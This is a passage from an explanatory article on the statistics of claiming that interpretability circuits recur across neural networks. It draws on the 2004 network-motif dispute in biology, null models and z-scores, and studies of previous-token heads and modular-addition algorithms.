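# Statistical standards for claiming that circuits recur universally across different models

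## Circuits, network motifs and the claim of universality

In the study of neural networks, universality is the claim that separately trained networks develop the same internal mechanisms. The claim belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the part-by-part study of how a trained network turns its input into its output. Training produces these mechanisms without anyone designing them, by adjusting the network's weights, which start as random numbers, until the outputs are good. When a researcher finds an interpretable mechanism in one network and a very similar one in another, the resemblance could have several causes, and only some of them justify expecting the mechanism in a third. Telling the causes apart is largely a statistical problem. Biologists faced a closely related problem in the early 2000s, when they began counting small wiring patterns in the gene networks of living cells.

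### A circuit that closes quotation marks

Interpretability researchers use the word "circuit" for a subset of a network's components and connections that they think carries out a particular computation. A component is any part that a researcher can name and intervene on, such as a single neuron, an attention head (which moves information from earlier words to later ones in a language model), or a learned feature (a pattern of activity that tracks some property of the input). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a circuit as a subgraph of a graph whose nodes are the network's components and whose edges are the flow of information between them.

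Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a circuit small enough to understand in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. They trained language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron kept only a few connections. The circuit closes Python strings, which can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same kind. In the earliest layer, a detector neuron activates on either kind of opening mark, while a type neuron goes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the detector neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the type neuron's signal to the end of the string, which makes the model more likely to predict the matching mark.

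A diagram like that is a hypothesis until someone tests it by interfering with the network. Ablation, the blunter way to interfere, removes a component's activity. Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, which freezes components at their average activity over the training data. The model could still do the task when they froze everything outside the circuit, so the circuit is sufficient. Performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit, so it is also necessary. Either result alone would be weak evidence, because a whole network is trivially sufficient for anything it does, and a component can be necessary without doing the computation, just as a radio needs its fuse but the fuse doesn't produce the sound.

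Patching is more delicate. The researcher replaces a component's activity with the activity the same component had on another input, and measures

effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run),

where M is some score of the output, such as how strongly the model prefers the right quotation mark. If the type neuron really carries the kind of mark, then giving it, during a double-quoted string, its value from a single-quoted one should push the model toward a single mark. Gao and colleagues ran a version of this test at one remove. They coupled another sparse model to an ordinary dense one (a model with no forced zeros), altered the quote-type signal in the sparse model, and translated the alteration into the dense model's activity. The dense model's probability of writing a single mark rose steeply.

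Few circuits are this tidy. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. Circuits also lack clear boundaries. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) states more generally that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. Comparing circuits across two models therefore means comparing two estimates, each with its own error.

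### From convergent learning to the universality hypothesis

Researchers were studying whether different networks learn the same features before "circuit" took on its present meaning. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures, changing only the random starting weights. The four scored almost identically, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for the neuron in the same layer of another whose activity correlated with it best. Some neurons had near-perfect matches, while others had no close match, and the lowest best-match correlations in the first layer were near 0.3. Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share a core of features, but that rarer features appear in only some of them. The study compared individual neurons and small groups of neurons,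 and did not test whether the connections between them also match.

Five years later Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned the question into a hypothesis and extended it to the connections between features. The last of their three "speculative claims" was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle, in four well-known families of image model, and in models trained on photographs of places as well as on the usual pictures of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. They also recognised that correlations like those of 2015 could not settle the matter, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies will tend to fire on the same pictures even though they are different features. Instead, they wanted researchers to characterise features over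 several layers, establish that the same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models, and then show that the weights between them have the same structure in each model.

Olah and colleagues thought that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers might compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it mostly failed, they thought, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Later authors have been more pessimistic about what failure would mean. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) describe the hypothesis as suggesting that "similar networks trained on similar data will form similar circuits". They think the prospects for interpreting large models are dire if both this and a companion hypothesis about the shape of data are false.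 Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that efforts to understand language models would then be "practically doomed to failure".

If circuits do not recur across models, researchers could still interpret one model at a time, so pessimism about interpretability seems overdone. But they would have to start from scratch with each new model, which is a lot of work when developers replace their models so often.

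The hypothesis has also narrowed. The 2020 wording covers different models and different tasks, whereas the 2025 wording covers similar networks and similar data, without a measure of how similar they must be. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that the hypothesis "lacks operational specification", which seems right. The survey by Barez and colleagues does distinguish between convergence on algorithms and convergence on their encodings. Networks might learn the same algorithm but encode it differently, or they might share the encoding as well. The survey finds more support for the first possibility.

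### Motifs, null models and z-scores

*Zoom In* introduced the idea of "circuit motifs" to the field along with universality. Olah and colleagues used the term for abstract arrangements that they kept noticing in image models. In one motif, the network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then merges the two. The essay's glossary credits the term to systems biology and cites a textbook by Uri Alon of the Weizmann Institute of Science. Alon had in turn looked to engineering, and *All in the network family* quotes his wish to "break the network down into elementary circuits and building blocks".

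In biology, the definition of a network motif includes a statistical test. *Network motifs and their origins* (Stone, Simberloff and Artzy-Randrup, 2019) defines motifs as wiring patterns that appear "significantly more often than in compatible randomized networks", and traces the concept's arrival in systems biology to a 2002 paper by Milo, Alon and colleagues. The networks studied were often transcription networks, in which the nodes are genes and an arrow from A to B means that A's protein helps switch B on or off. The best-known motif is the feed-forward loop, where A connects to B, B to C, and A also directly to C. According to *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns*, this loop has an important role in the bacterium *E. coli* in regulating genes in response to lasting rather than passing signals.

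Counting the loops in a network settles little, because any large tangle of arrows contains some by accident. Hence the null model: a procedure that generates what one would see if the claimed effect were absent, while holding stated properties fixed. For motifs, the usual procedure is to rewire the arrows at random many times over, letting every gene keep its original number of incoming and outgoing arrows, and to count the loops in each scrambled copy. The z-score then expresses the surprise as a single number:

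z = (observed count − mean count in the scrambled copies) / standard deviation of those counts.

If a real network has 30 feed-forward loops and its randomly rewired copies average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, then z = (30 − 10) / 4 = 5. The real network's count is five standard deviations above the average for the rewired copies.

Randomly rewired networks differ according to the rules used to rewire them, so a pattern's z-score depends on the null model as well as the network. When *Stability from Structure* switched randomisation methods on the same metabolic network, patterns that had been over-represented became under-represented, and vice versa.

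*Zoom In* described circuit motifs without counting them or testing them against a null model. That was reasonable in an exploratory essay, but later work uses the term for a more ambitious claim. Gao and colleagues find it plausible that language models learn "universal circuit motifs" common to sparse and dense models of all sizes. Their most suggestive evidence concerns a circuit that judges how deeply a list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Averaging dilutes the signal as the text gets longer, so they predicted that the sparse model would misjudge the depth of long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This shared weakness is consistent with a shared mechanism, but different mechanisms can fail on the same input.

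### Four reasons why a circuit might recur

Recurrence is the bare finding that the same circuit, under some stated definition, appears in several models. At least four things can produce it.

A large enough search will find some matches by chance. *Detecting Convergence of Amino Acid Physicochemical Properties* searched more than 4.6 million protein sites in 116 mammals for changes common to echolocating bats and toothed whales. To account for chance matches, it divided the number of matches by the number expected from evolution without selection. The matching procedure of Li and colleagues carries the same risk in neural networks. It always picks the best of 96 candidates in the first layer and the best of 384 in the third, so even a neuron with no true counterpart gets a partner that looks better than a typical pairing.

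When models share ancestry, their resemblance is real but did not arise independently. In biology, a duplicated gene initially has the same connections as the original, and *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* cites work suggesting that random duplication and mutation could produce motifs without natural selection. Among neural networks, the obvious case is two models fine-tuned from the same weights. A subtler case is the coupled models of Gao and colleagues, who trained the sparse model to match the dense model's activity. A circuit common to both would mainly show that the training had worked.

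The rules by which a network forms can make a pattern common whether or not it does anything useful. If nodes cluster in space and connect mostly to their neighbours, the network will contain many triangles, and *Extracting Labeled Topological Patterns from Samples of Networks* warns that a null model without such formation rules will falsely assign significance to them. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are a clear example of the same problem. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later layer reads. An attention head in one layer can therefore feed heads in both of the next two layers, and the second of these three heads can also feed the third. These connections form a feed-forward loop, and an untrained transformer has as many of these loops as a trained one.

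Almost any two circuits will look alike when researchers draw them at the level of whole components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits drawn this way for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP blocks, the large processing units that make up much of each layer.

A circuit is convergent when independent training runs each find it because it is useful. Bats and whales acquired echolocation separately, and *Evolutionary sparse learning with paired species contrast reveals the shared genetic basis* calls this one of the best-studied cases of convergent evolution. Modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, is a good candidate for convergence in neural networks. Earlier researchers had reported that two transformer designs solve it with different circuits, the "Clock" and the "Pizza". Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined both designs and found that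 they arrange the pairs of input numbers on the same disc-shaped surface. A simpler network that receives the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, arranges the pairs on a torus, the surface of a ring. Because the disc is a projection of the torus, they count all of these as one class of solution, though a stricter criterion might separate them into two.

Only convergence supports universality in the strong, periodic-table sense. That sense covers networks nobody has examined yet, from other developers, with other data and perhaps another architecture. The only thing these networks are sure to share with those already studied is the task, so the task itself must lead training to the circuit. There is no reason to expect a circuit that recurs through shared ancestry to appear outside that family, and a circuit that recurs because of a constraint is not evidence that training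 found anything.

Shared ancestry and architectural constraints can still be excellent grounds for predicting that a circuit will recur. If an engineer has built a monitor around a circuit in one model, shared ancestry is a reason to expect the monitor to work on a fine-tuned successor, which starts from the same weights. A pattern that the architecture forces is an even safer basis for prediction, as long as developers keep the architecture. Coincidence alone provides no basis. Predictions become unreliable when someone finds a circuit in five related models and expects it in an unrelated one.

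The causes can also act together, and recurrence alone does not show how much each contributed. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares two models of computer code and finds that both have circuits for the same concepts but process them at different depths. The paper acknowledges that a comparison of only two models cannot show whether this difference comes from training data, architecture, initial weights or the course of training. The similarities are no easier to attribute. A large z-score does not identify the cause either, because a null model can rule out only the effects it is able to generate. *What Determines the Assembly of Transcriptional Network Motifs in Escherichia coli?* makes a similar point about biology. Even if a pattern is clearly over-represented and selection has preserved every link in it, selection did not necessarily favour each instance of the pattern as a working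 unit.

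## The dispute over network motifs in biology

In 2004, biologists argued publicly about how much they could conclude from a large z-score. Critics objected that the randomised networks lacked features that real networks acquire as they form, so anyone comparing the two could mistake traces of a network's formation for the effects of natural selection. They did not dispute the number of motifs in the real networks.

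### Counting patterns in genes, neurons and food webs

In *Network Motifs*, Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues (2002) searched for over-represented patterns in networks with little in common: gene regulation in *E. coli* and in yeast, the neurons of the nematode *C. elegans*, seven food webs, electronic circuits and the hyperlinks within one web domain. Arrows can connect three nodes in 13 distinct ways and four nodes in 199, and the researchers counted how often each pattern occurred.

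For comparison, they made randomised copies of each network, usually 1,000, by edge switching. This procedure starts from the real network and repeatedly picks two arrows at random, say A→B and C→D, and swaps their targets to give A→D and C→B, unless one of those arrows already exists. Each swap preserves every node's in-degree and out-degree (its numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows). This matters because a gene that controls dozens of others will take part in many patterns, whichever genes those are.

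According to the paper's supplementary web material, the randomised copies used for three-node patterns also kept each node's number of two-way connections. The copies used for four-node patterns contained each of the 13 three-node patterns exactly as often as the real network did. Otherwise, a four-node pattern could look unusually common merely because it contained a feed-forward loop. A pattern counted as a motif if fewer than 1 in 100 randomised copies contained it at least as often as the real network did, if it occurred in the real network at least four times on completely separate sets of nodes, and if its count there exceeded the average across the copies by more than 10 per cent.

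The feed-forward loop and the bi-fan, in which two nodes each connect to the same two targets, passed in all three networks below.

| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Feed-forward loops | In randomised copies | z | Bi-fans | In randomised copies | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | 685 | 1,052 | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
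| *C. elegans* neurons | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, which Milo and colleagues rounded, so they do not reproduce the z-scores exactly. The worm's excess of feed-forward loops is modest compared with the others. The worm's most surprising pattern was the bi-parallel, in which one node connects to two intermediates that both connect to the same target. The worm has 227 of these, against an average of 35 in the randomised copies, which gives a z-score of 20.

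Milo and colleagues thought that the motifs shared by gene networks and neural networks might reflect "a fundamental similarity in the design constraints". Both kinds of network carry information from sensors to effectors, and the feed-forward loop's ability to ignore brief signals would be useful to both a worm and a bacterium. The researchers also suggested that motifs may define universal classes of networks, but they allowed for a looser interpretation, in which motifs arise from whatever constraints a network evolved under.

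*Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (2004), from the same group, extended the comparison from single motifs to whole profiles, which record how over- or under-represented each small pattern is. Networks from unrelated systems had very similar profiles. The gene networks of microorganisms formed one "superfamily", while neuronal wiring, protein signalling and the gene networks that guide development formed another. Every profile depended on the same kind of randomised baseline, which the critics objected to.

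### Motifs in networks that nobody selected

Edge switching removes any selection for particular patterns, so researchers treated it as a null model for selection. But it also removes every other influence on which nodes connect, except the properties it explicitly preserves. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, argued that this made the test unreliable, and they took the worm as their main example. The worm's neurons sit in clusters, and neighbouring neurons are more likely to connect than distant ones. Edge switching ignores distance, so a neuron in the head is as likely to receive a new partner in the tail as one nearby. Yet locality alone produces many triangles, and some of these will be feed-forward loops whether or not they benefit the animal.

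To demonstrate the effect, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues built a toy network of 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid. They connected the nodes at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, and compared the result with 2,000 randomised networks made by edge switching. The feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel were all over-represented, with z-scores above 2. Milo and colleagues had reported the same patterns in the worm, but the toy network had no history of selection. The critics added that it reproduced the worm's whole profile of three-node patterns "with reasonable realism", which surprised them because they had not tried to model the worm realistically.

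One such example is enough to show that rejecting a null model does not establish selection. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also concluded that the worm's motifs were more likely to come from local wiring than from selection for particular functions. The toy network gives much weaker support for that conclusion, because they had not fitted it to the worm's neurons, and a z-score above 2 is far from the worm's 20 for the bi-parallel. The randomisation they describe also preserved only the in-degrees and out-degrees, whereas Milo and colleagues had held the three-node counts fixed as well when testing four-node patterns. Holding those counts fixed would have preserved some of the clustering in the randomised copies, so the test for the bi-fan and bi-parallel was less strict in the toy network than in the worm.

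The critics used preferential attachment to explain motifs in gene networks, where an arrow represents a protein that binds to DNA and locality in space is not a plausible explanation. Under this growth rule, each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. The rule produces a few heavily connected hubs, as in many biological networks, and has no built-in preference for any motif. The feed-forward loop was always significantly over-represented when Artzy-Randrup and colleagues made every arrow run from an older node to a newer one, but it was significantly under-represented when they set the direction of each arrow at random.

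Part of the difference arises because, if arrows always run from old nodes to new ones, no path can return to its starting point, so every closed triple must be a feed-forward loop. If directions are random, some triples form cycles instead. The two networks differ only in the rule for arrow direction, but a biologist who applied the usual reading would conclude that evolution had favoured the loop in one and disfavoured it in the other.

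The objection about food webs was different. Arrows in these networks run from a species to its prey, and Milo and colleagues had found the bi-parallel over-represented in all seven webs and a three-step food chain over-represented in five. They had also found fewer feed-forward loops than expected, and suggested that selection acts against animals that feed at two levels of the chain. But a randomised food web keeps only the number of predators and prey that each species has, so it may well include water fleas that eat perch. No ecologist believed that feeding links were random in that sense, and Artzy-Randrup and colleagues thought ecologists would learn little from rejecting the idea.

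They also criticised the common baseline in *Superfamilies*. A null model that includes spatial clustering may suit neurons but not gene regulation, so no single baseline can be right for both. Suppose the worm's feed-forward loops came from spatial clustering and a bacterium's came from selection. Against a baseline that leaves out both causes, the two networks would look unusual in the same way, and a researcher might mistake this for a common design principle. *Superfamilies* does group geometric networks with power grids and protein structures, apart from neuronal wiring, which is some evidence that the profiles can be used to distinguish geometry from biology. However, researchers usually draw power grids and protein structures without arrows, so the grouping doesn't settle whether a geometric network with arrows would have a profile like that of the worm's neurons.

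In a note at the end of the comment, the critics proposed a better test. Once biologists had mapped the networks of several organisms, they could check whether a given function, such as controlling the gene for a particular protein, tends to depend on the same motif in diverse organisms. Milo and colleagues had already observed that their motifs appear in evolutionarily unrelated gene systems with different functions. The critics' test would keep the function the same and vary the organism, which is much closer to what interpretability researchers mean by universality. A positive result would strengthen the case for selection, though common descent could also produce it if the organisms were too closely related.

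### What geometry predicts

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "Network Motifs"*. Two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon (2005), then worked out the mathematics of the geometric explanation in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. They placed nodes on a lattice, connected them with a probability that falls with distance, and derived how many copies of each small pattern to expect.

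The core of the argument needs only rough counting. Take a network of N nodes, each with k outgoing arrows on average. If distance plays no part, there are about N³ ways to choose the three nodes of a feed-forward loop, and each of its three arrows exists with probability k/N. The expected number of loops is

N³ × (k/N)³ = k³,

which does not depend on the size of the network. Now let nodes on a flat grid connect only within a distance of about R. There are still N choices for the first node, but only about R² for each of the others, and each arrow exists with probability of about k/R². The expected number becomes

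N × R² × R² × (k/R²)³ = N k³/R²,

up to a constant. This number grows with N.

Itzkovitz and Alon also calculated the constants in their formula. The constant is 9/64 if connections are equally likely anywhere within a square neighbourhood reaching R steps in each direction. With 10,000 nodes, five outgoing arrows each and a reach of 10 steps, the formula gives about 1,760 feed-forward loops, compared with 125 if distance plays no part. By the same reasoning, every pattern with at least as many arrows as nodes, including the bi-fan and the bi-parallel, becomes a motif once a geometric network is large enough.

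The mathematics showed that the critics' point applied beyond their toy network. It also weakened a 2002 proposal by Milo and colleagues, who had cut pieces of various sizes out of the *E. coli* network. They found that feed-forward loops made up about the same fraction of three-node patterns in small pieces as in large ones, whereas in randomised versions of the network the fraction fell sharply as the pieces grew. Milo and colleagues thought this contrast might be a unifying property of evolved or designed systems, but Itzkovitz and Alon found it in geometric networks too, which had neither evolved nor been designed for any purpose.

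If geometry also explains motifs, every pattern in the class should be over-represented at once, but most real networks have only some of them as motifs. The feedback loop, in which A connects to B, B to C and C back to A, allows a sharper test. Itzkovitz and Alon found that a geometric network should contain one feedback loop for every three feed-forward loops, regardless of the number of dimensions or how quickly the probability of a connection falls with distance.

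Konagurthu and Lesk (2008), in *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks*, derive the ratio by listing the possible arrow directions. Three nodes with one arrow between each pair can have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements. Two are cycles, clockwise or anticlockwise, and the other six are feed-forward loops, which gives 1:3. Distance affects whether three nodes are all connected, but if both directions are equally likely, it does not affect which kind of loop they form. The same reasoning applies to a random network without geometry. A departure from the ratio is therefore evidence about how the arrows are directed, and it counts against locality only if local connections have no preferred direction.

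Real networks depart from the 1:3 ratio, some by a wide margin. Itzkovitz and Alon compared them with two versions of the geometric model, one with no preferred direction and one in which all arrows point the same way along a line. Because this ratio can shift when some nodes have many more arrows than others, they also used two pairs of four-node patterns. The patterns within each pair have identical in-degrees and out-degrees, so their ratio is insensitive to the degrees in the network as a whole.

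| Network | Feedback : feed-forward loops | First degree-matched pair | Second degree-matched pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network | 1 : 13 | 3 : 1 | neither present |
| Web pages | 1 : 400 | 0.3 : 1 | 1 : 0.23 |
| Worm, all connections | 1 : 22 | 0.84 : 1 | 1 : 1.9 |
| Worm, strong connections only | 0 : 40 | 0.08 : 1 | neither present |
| Geometric model, no preferred direction | 1 : 3 | 2 : 1 | 1 : 2 |
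| Geometric model, one direction only | 0 : 1 | 0.8 : 1 | 1 : 2.5 |

Some of these rows are stronger evidence than others. The social network had one feedback loop and 13 feed-forward loops. The geometric ratio predicts three or four feedback loops out of 14, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. The full worm network had 72 feedback loops and about 1,600 feed-forward loops. For that many feed-forward loops, geometry with no preferred direction would predict more than 500 feedback loops.

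Even so, the worm's 1:22 ratio does not reflect geometry alone, because uneven degrees can also skew it. Konagurthu and Lesk consider a hub with 2 incoming and 20 outgoing arrows. If someone adds an arrow at random between two of the hub's neighbours, the new triple is a feed-forward loop 91 per cent of the time and a cycle 9 per cent. Itzkovitz and Alon acknowledge in a note that their statement about feedback loops applies to geometric networks that do not preserve the real degrees. The degree-matched pairs avoid this problem, and on those the full worm network is harder to distinguish from a geometric one. Its 0.84:1 ratio is far from the undirected model's 2:1 but almost equal to the one-way model's 0.8:1, while its 1:1.9 ratio is close to the undirected model's 1:2.

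A preferred direction is a reasonable thing to expect in a worm, since its sensory neurons lie mostly in the head and signals travel from them toward the motor neurons. The effect on feedback loops is simple to calculate for nodes on a line. If each arrow runs with the flow with probability a, then a closed triple is a cycle with probability

a²(1 − a) + a(1 − a)² = a(1 − a).

With a = 1/2 this is 1/4, which is the 1:3 ratio again. To reach 1:22, about 95 per cent of the arrows must run with the flow. If all of them do, there are no cycles and every closed triple is a feed-forward loop. Transformers are at this extreme by construction because their layers feed only later layers, so the ratio used to distinguish between explanations in a worm would be useless for them.

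The one-way model allows no two-way connections, but the worm has many. Even if only 95 per cent of arrows ran with the flow, there would be only about a sixth as many two-way connections as in the same network without a flow. In *Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain*, Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii (2004) found more two-way pairs than in randomised networks with the same degrees, and cited earlier work that attributed the excess to neurons lying next to each other. Locality seems to account for the two-way pairs and direction for the missing feedback loops, but neither of Itzkovitz and Alon's models fits both. They suggested adding a bias toward two-way connections to the model.

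Reigl and colleagues also tested the geometric explanation while keeping every neuron's degrees fixed, a control missing from the comparison with the 1:3 ratio. They reasoned that locality should make every pattern in which all three neurons connect with one another over-represented. The feed-forward loop was over-represented, but the feedback loop was not. They then asked whether the loops reflect a three-stage pathway from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons. About 40 per cent of the loops did not fit such a pathway, and the excess persisted among the interneurons alone. They conceded that locality and a forward flow together might explain the feed-forward loop.

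Itzkovitz and Alon drew a firmer conclusion about the worm's strong connections, where at least five synapses join the two neurons. They inferred that geometry alone does not produce the motifs found there and that biological function probably contributes. These connections form no feedback loops, which is consistent with a one-way flow, but the first degree-matched pair has a ratio of 0.08:1, a tenth of what the one-way model predicts. The claim that geometry alone is insufficient is well supported, but inferring a role for function requires ruling out other explanations, which a poor fit to two geometric models cannot do.

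### What each side established

The critics were right that rejecting the null model does not establish selection, and the choice of null model still matters greatly. Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026), in *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, avoided the problem of locality by keeping the worm's wiring unchanged and randomising only the signs of the connections, meaning which excite and which inhibit. When they shuffled the chemical messengers among the neurons and worked out the signs again, 49 patterns were significantly over-represented and 8 under-represented. When they shuffled the signs directly, 179 were over-represented and 194 under-represented, and two patterns changed from over-represented to under-represented. Both procedures are sensible, but they preserve different features of the animal.

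Milo and colleagues had shown that the number of connections at each node does not explain the patterns they found. That result holds despite the toy networks, but the size of the effect is less certain. Konagurthu and Lesk counted the same 40 feed-forward loops in *E. coli* but averaged 24 in randomised networks that were meant to follow the same rules, giving a z-score of only 1.3. In *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"*, Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues acknowledged a bias in one common method of generating such networks, though they had used a different one. *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* disputes the statistical assumptions behind the usual tests.

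The geometric work made the most progress because it moved the argument away from whether motifs exist. Both selection and locality predict an excess of feed-forward loops in the worm, so finding the excess barely helps anyone choose between them. In terms of probability,

odds after = odds before × P(observation | selection) / P(observation | locality).

Suppose selection would produce the excess in 95 per cent of cases and locality in 90 per cent. Observing the excess then raises the odds of selection over locality by a factor of only about 1.06. These figures are invented, but any two similar probabilities would give a factor close to 1. A larger z-score makes the excess more certain without changing that factor much. The frequency of feedback loops is far more informative, because locality without a preferred direction leads to a definite prediction about it, and that prediction is wrong.

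A model with both locality and flow can match almost any ratio of feedback to feed-forward loops if the strength of the flow is free to vary. A fair test would set the strength from that ratio and then check whether the model predicts the other patterns. The degree-matched pairs and the two-way connections partly provide such a test. If a model without selection predicted all the other patterns correctly, there would be little reason to use selection to explain the counts.

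The selection hypothesis would have to be tested in the same way, and in this dispute it hardly was. If evolution favours feed-forward loops, they should be common relative to feedback loops, but the hypothesis doesn't specify how common, and a one-way flow would produce the same pattern. The failure of a geometric model therefore supports selection only slightly. Biologists who believe in selection rely mainly on other evidence, such as experiments on what individual motifs do in cells. To settle the matter by counting, they would need a selection hypothesis that specifies in advance which patterns should be common, how common, and in which parts of the network.

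## Stating the claim: the same circuit in what sense, and in which models

Calling a circuit universal doesn't specify what another network must contain to count as having the same circuit, or which networks the claim covers. Unless the claimant specifies both, no observation can contradict the claim. If researchers don't find the circuit in a new model, the claimant can reply that the model has it in another form, or that the claim never covered models of that kind.

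### Samples and populations

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) treats the second gap as a sampling problem. Psychologists study some people to learn about people in general, and their conclusions suffer because their samples over-represent English speakers from Western, industrialised countries. Interpretability researchers also study a few models hoping to learn about many, but they rarely specify which population of models the few are supposed to represent.

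Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and a population of models can vary in any of these. Someone who finds a circuit in GPT-2 might expect to find it in GPT-2 retrained from another seed, in larger versions of GPT-2, in any transformer trained on English text, or in any language model. Finding it in one network is weak evidence for the narrowest of these claims and almost no evidence for the broadest. Trott adds that nobody yet knows what a representative sample of language models would look like.

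Trott argues that if software could find the circuits in each new model automatically, researchers would have many circuits but would still need terms for comparing them.

### Five senses of "the same"

Trott proposes five such terms, or axes of correspondence, illustrated here with attention heads that perform some function X.

| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | All the models have heads that do X, wherever they are |
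| Developmental | When it appears in training | Heads that do X appear after about 2 billion tokens of text |
| Positional | Where it is in the network | Heads that do X lie about halfway through the layers |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | Heads that do X lie in the layer just after heads that do Y |
| Configurational | The geometry of its weights or activity | Heads that do X occupy the same region of weight space |

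The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the fifth head of layer 3 to do the same job in two models. It is more reasonable to base positional claims on layer or relative depth.

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two circuits must agree, and that agreement on the others adds confidence. Trott's example is the induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predicts whatever followed it. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and at similar relative depths, and they work together with heads that attend to the previous token. This pairing should count for less than the other similarities, because an induction circuit consists of such a pair by definition, so any induction circuit a researcher finds will include one.

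### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Trott tested timing and position on the simpler half of that pair, the heads that attend to the previous token. The models came from Pythia, a family of openly released language models that includes nine training runs with different seeds at each of several sizes. Trott used four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined each of the 36 models at 16 points in training while it processed ten English stories. Each head's score was the average share of attention that a token gives to the one just before it:

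R = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1),

where A(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens. A head that always looked exactly one token back would score 1.

Timing was very consistent across the models. At every size, the best head's score began to climb at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve fitted to all the models, with training step as its only input, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the best head's score (R-squared = 0.95). Position was much less consistent. In the smallest models the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and across sizes there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. It is therefore a good generalisation that these 36 models develop a previous-token head at around step 1,000, but not that they develop it in layer 3.

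The R-squared is slightly weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because all the curves start low and finish high, and curves like that will agree fairly well even if they rise at somewhat different times. Trott also found higher peaks in larger models, but each model's score is that of its best head, and larger models have more heads to choose from. A more serious limitation, which Trott acknowledges, is that the study identifies heads by where they attend and does not examine what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it leaves open the functional axis, which matters most. The study also covers only one family of models trained on one set of data. Trott chose this narrow population because if nothing generalised here, there would be little hope elsewhere.

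### Clocks and pizzas

Previous-token heads are so simple that they leave little to disagree about. Modular addition, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a clock face, better shows how the verdict on whether networks share a circuit depends on how the circuit is described. Small networks can learn modular addition perfectly and mathematicians understand it completely, yet researchers have disagreed for several years about whether different networks learn it the same way.

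Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo p = 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the point

(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.

The whole number k, called the frequency, determines how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

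The clock algorithm adds the two angles. It gives each possible answer c the score

Q = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum. To add angles the network has to multiply, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. Attention can do this multiplication.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. By the standard formulas for adding cosines and sines, the midpoint is

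cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

Its direction from the centre depends on the sum a + b, and its distance from the centre depends on the difference a − b. The network can work out the answer from the direction, using absolute values in place of multiplication, and the score becomes approximately

Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint even though their sums differ. A pizza network compensates by using several circles, since numbers opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues found that one pizza network was 32.8 per cent accurate when cut down to a single circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three. A clock network with three circles made no errors.

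They also devised two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity is how similarly small changes to the two inputs affect the output. It was 99 per cent in their example pizza network and 33 per cent in their example clock network. Distance irrelevance is how little the correct answer's score depends on the gap between a and b. It was 0.17 for the pizza and 0.85 for the clock.

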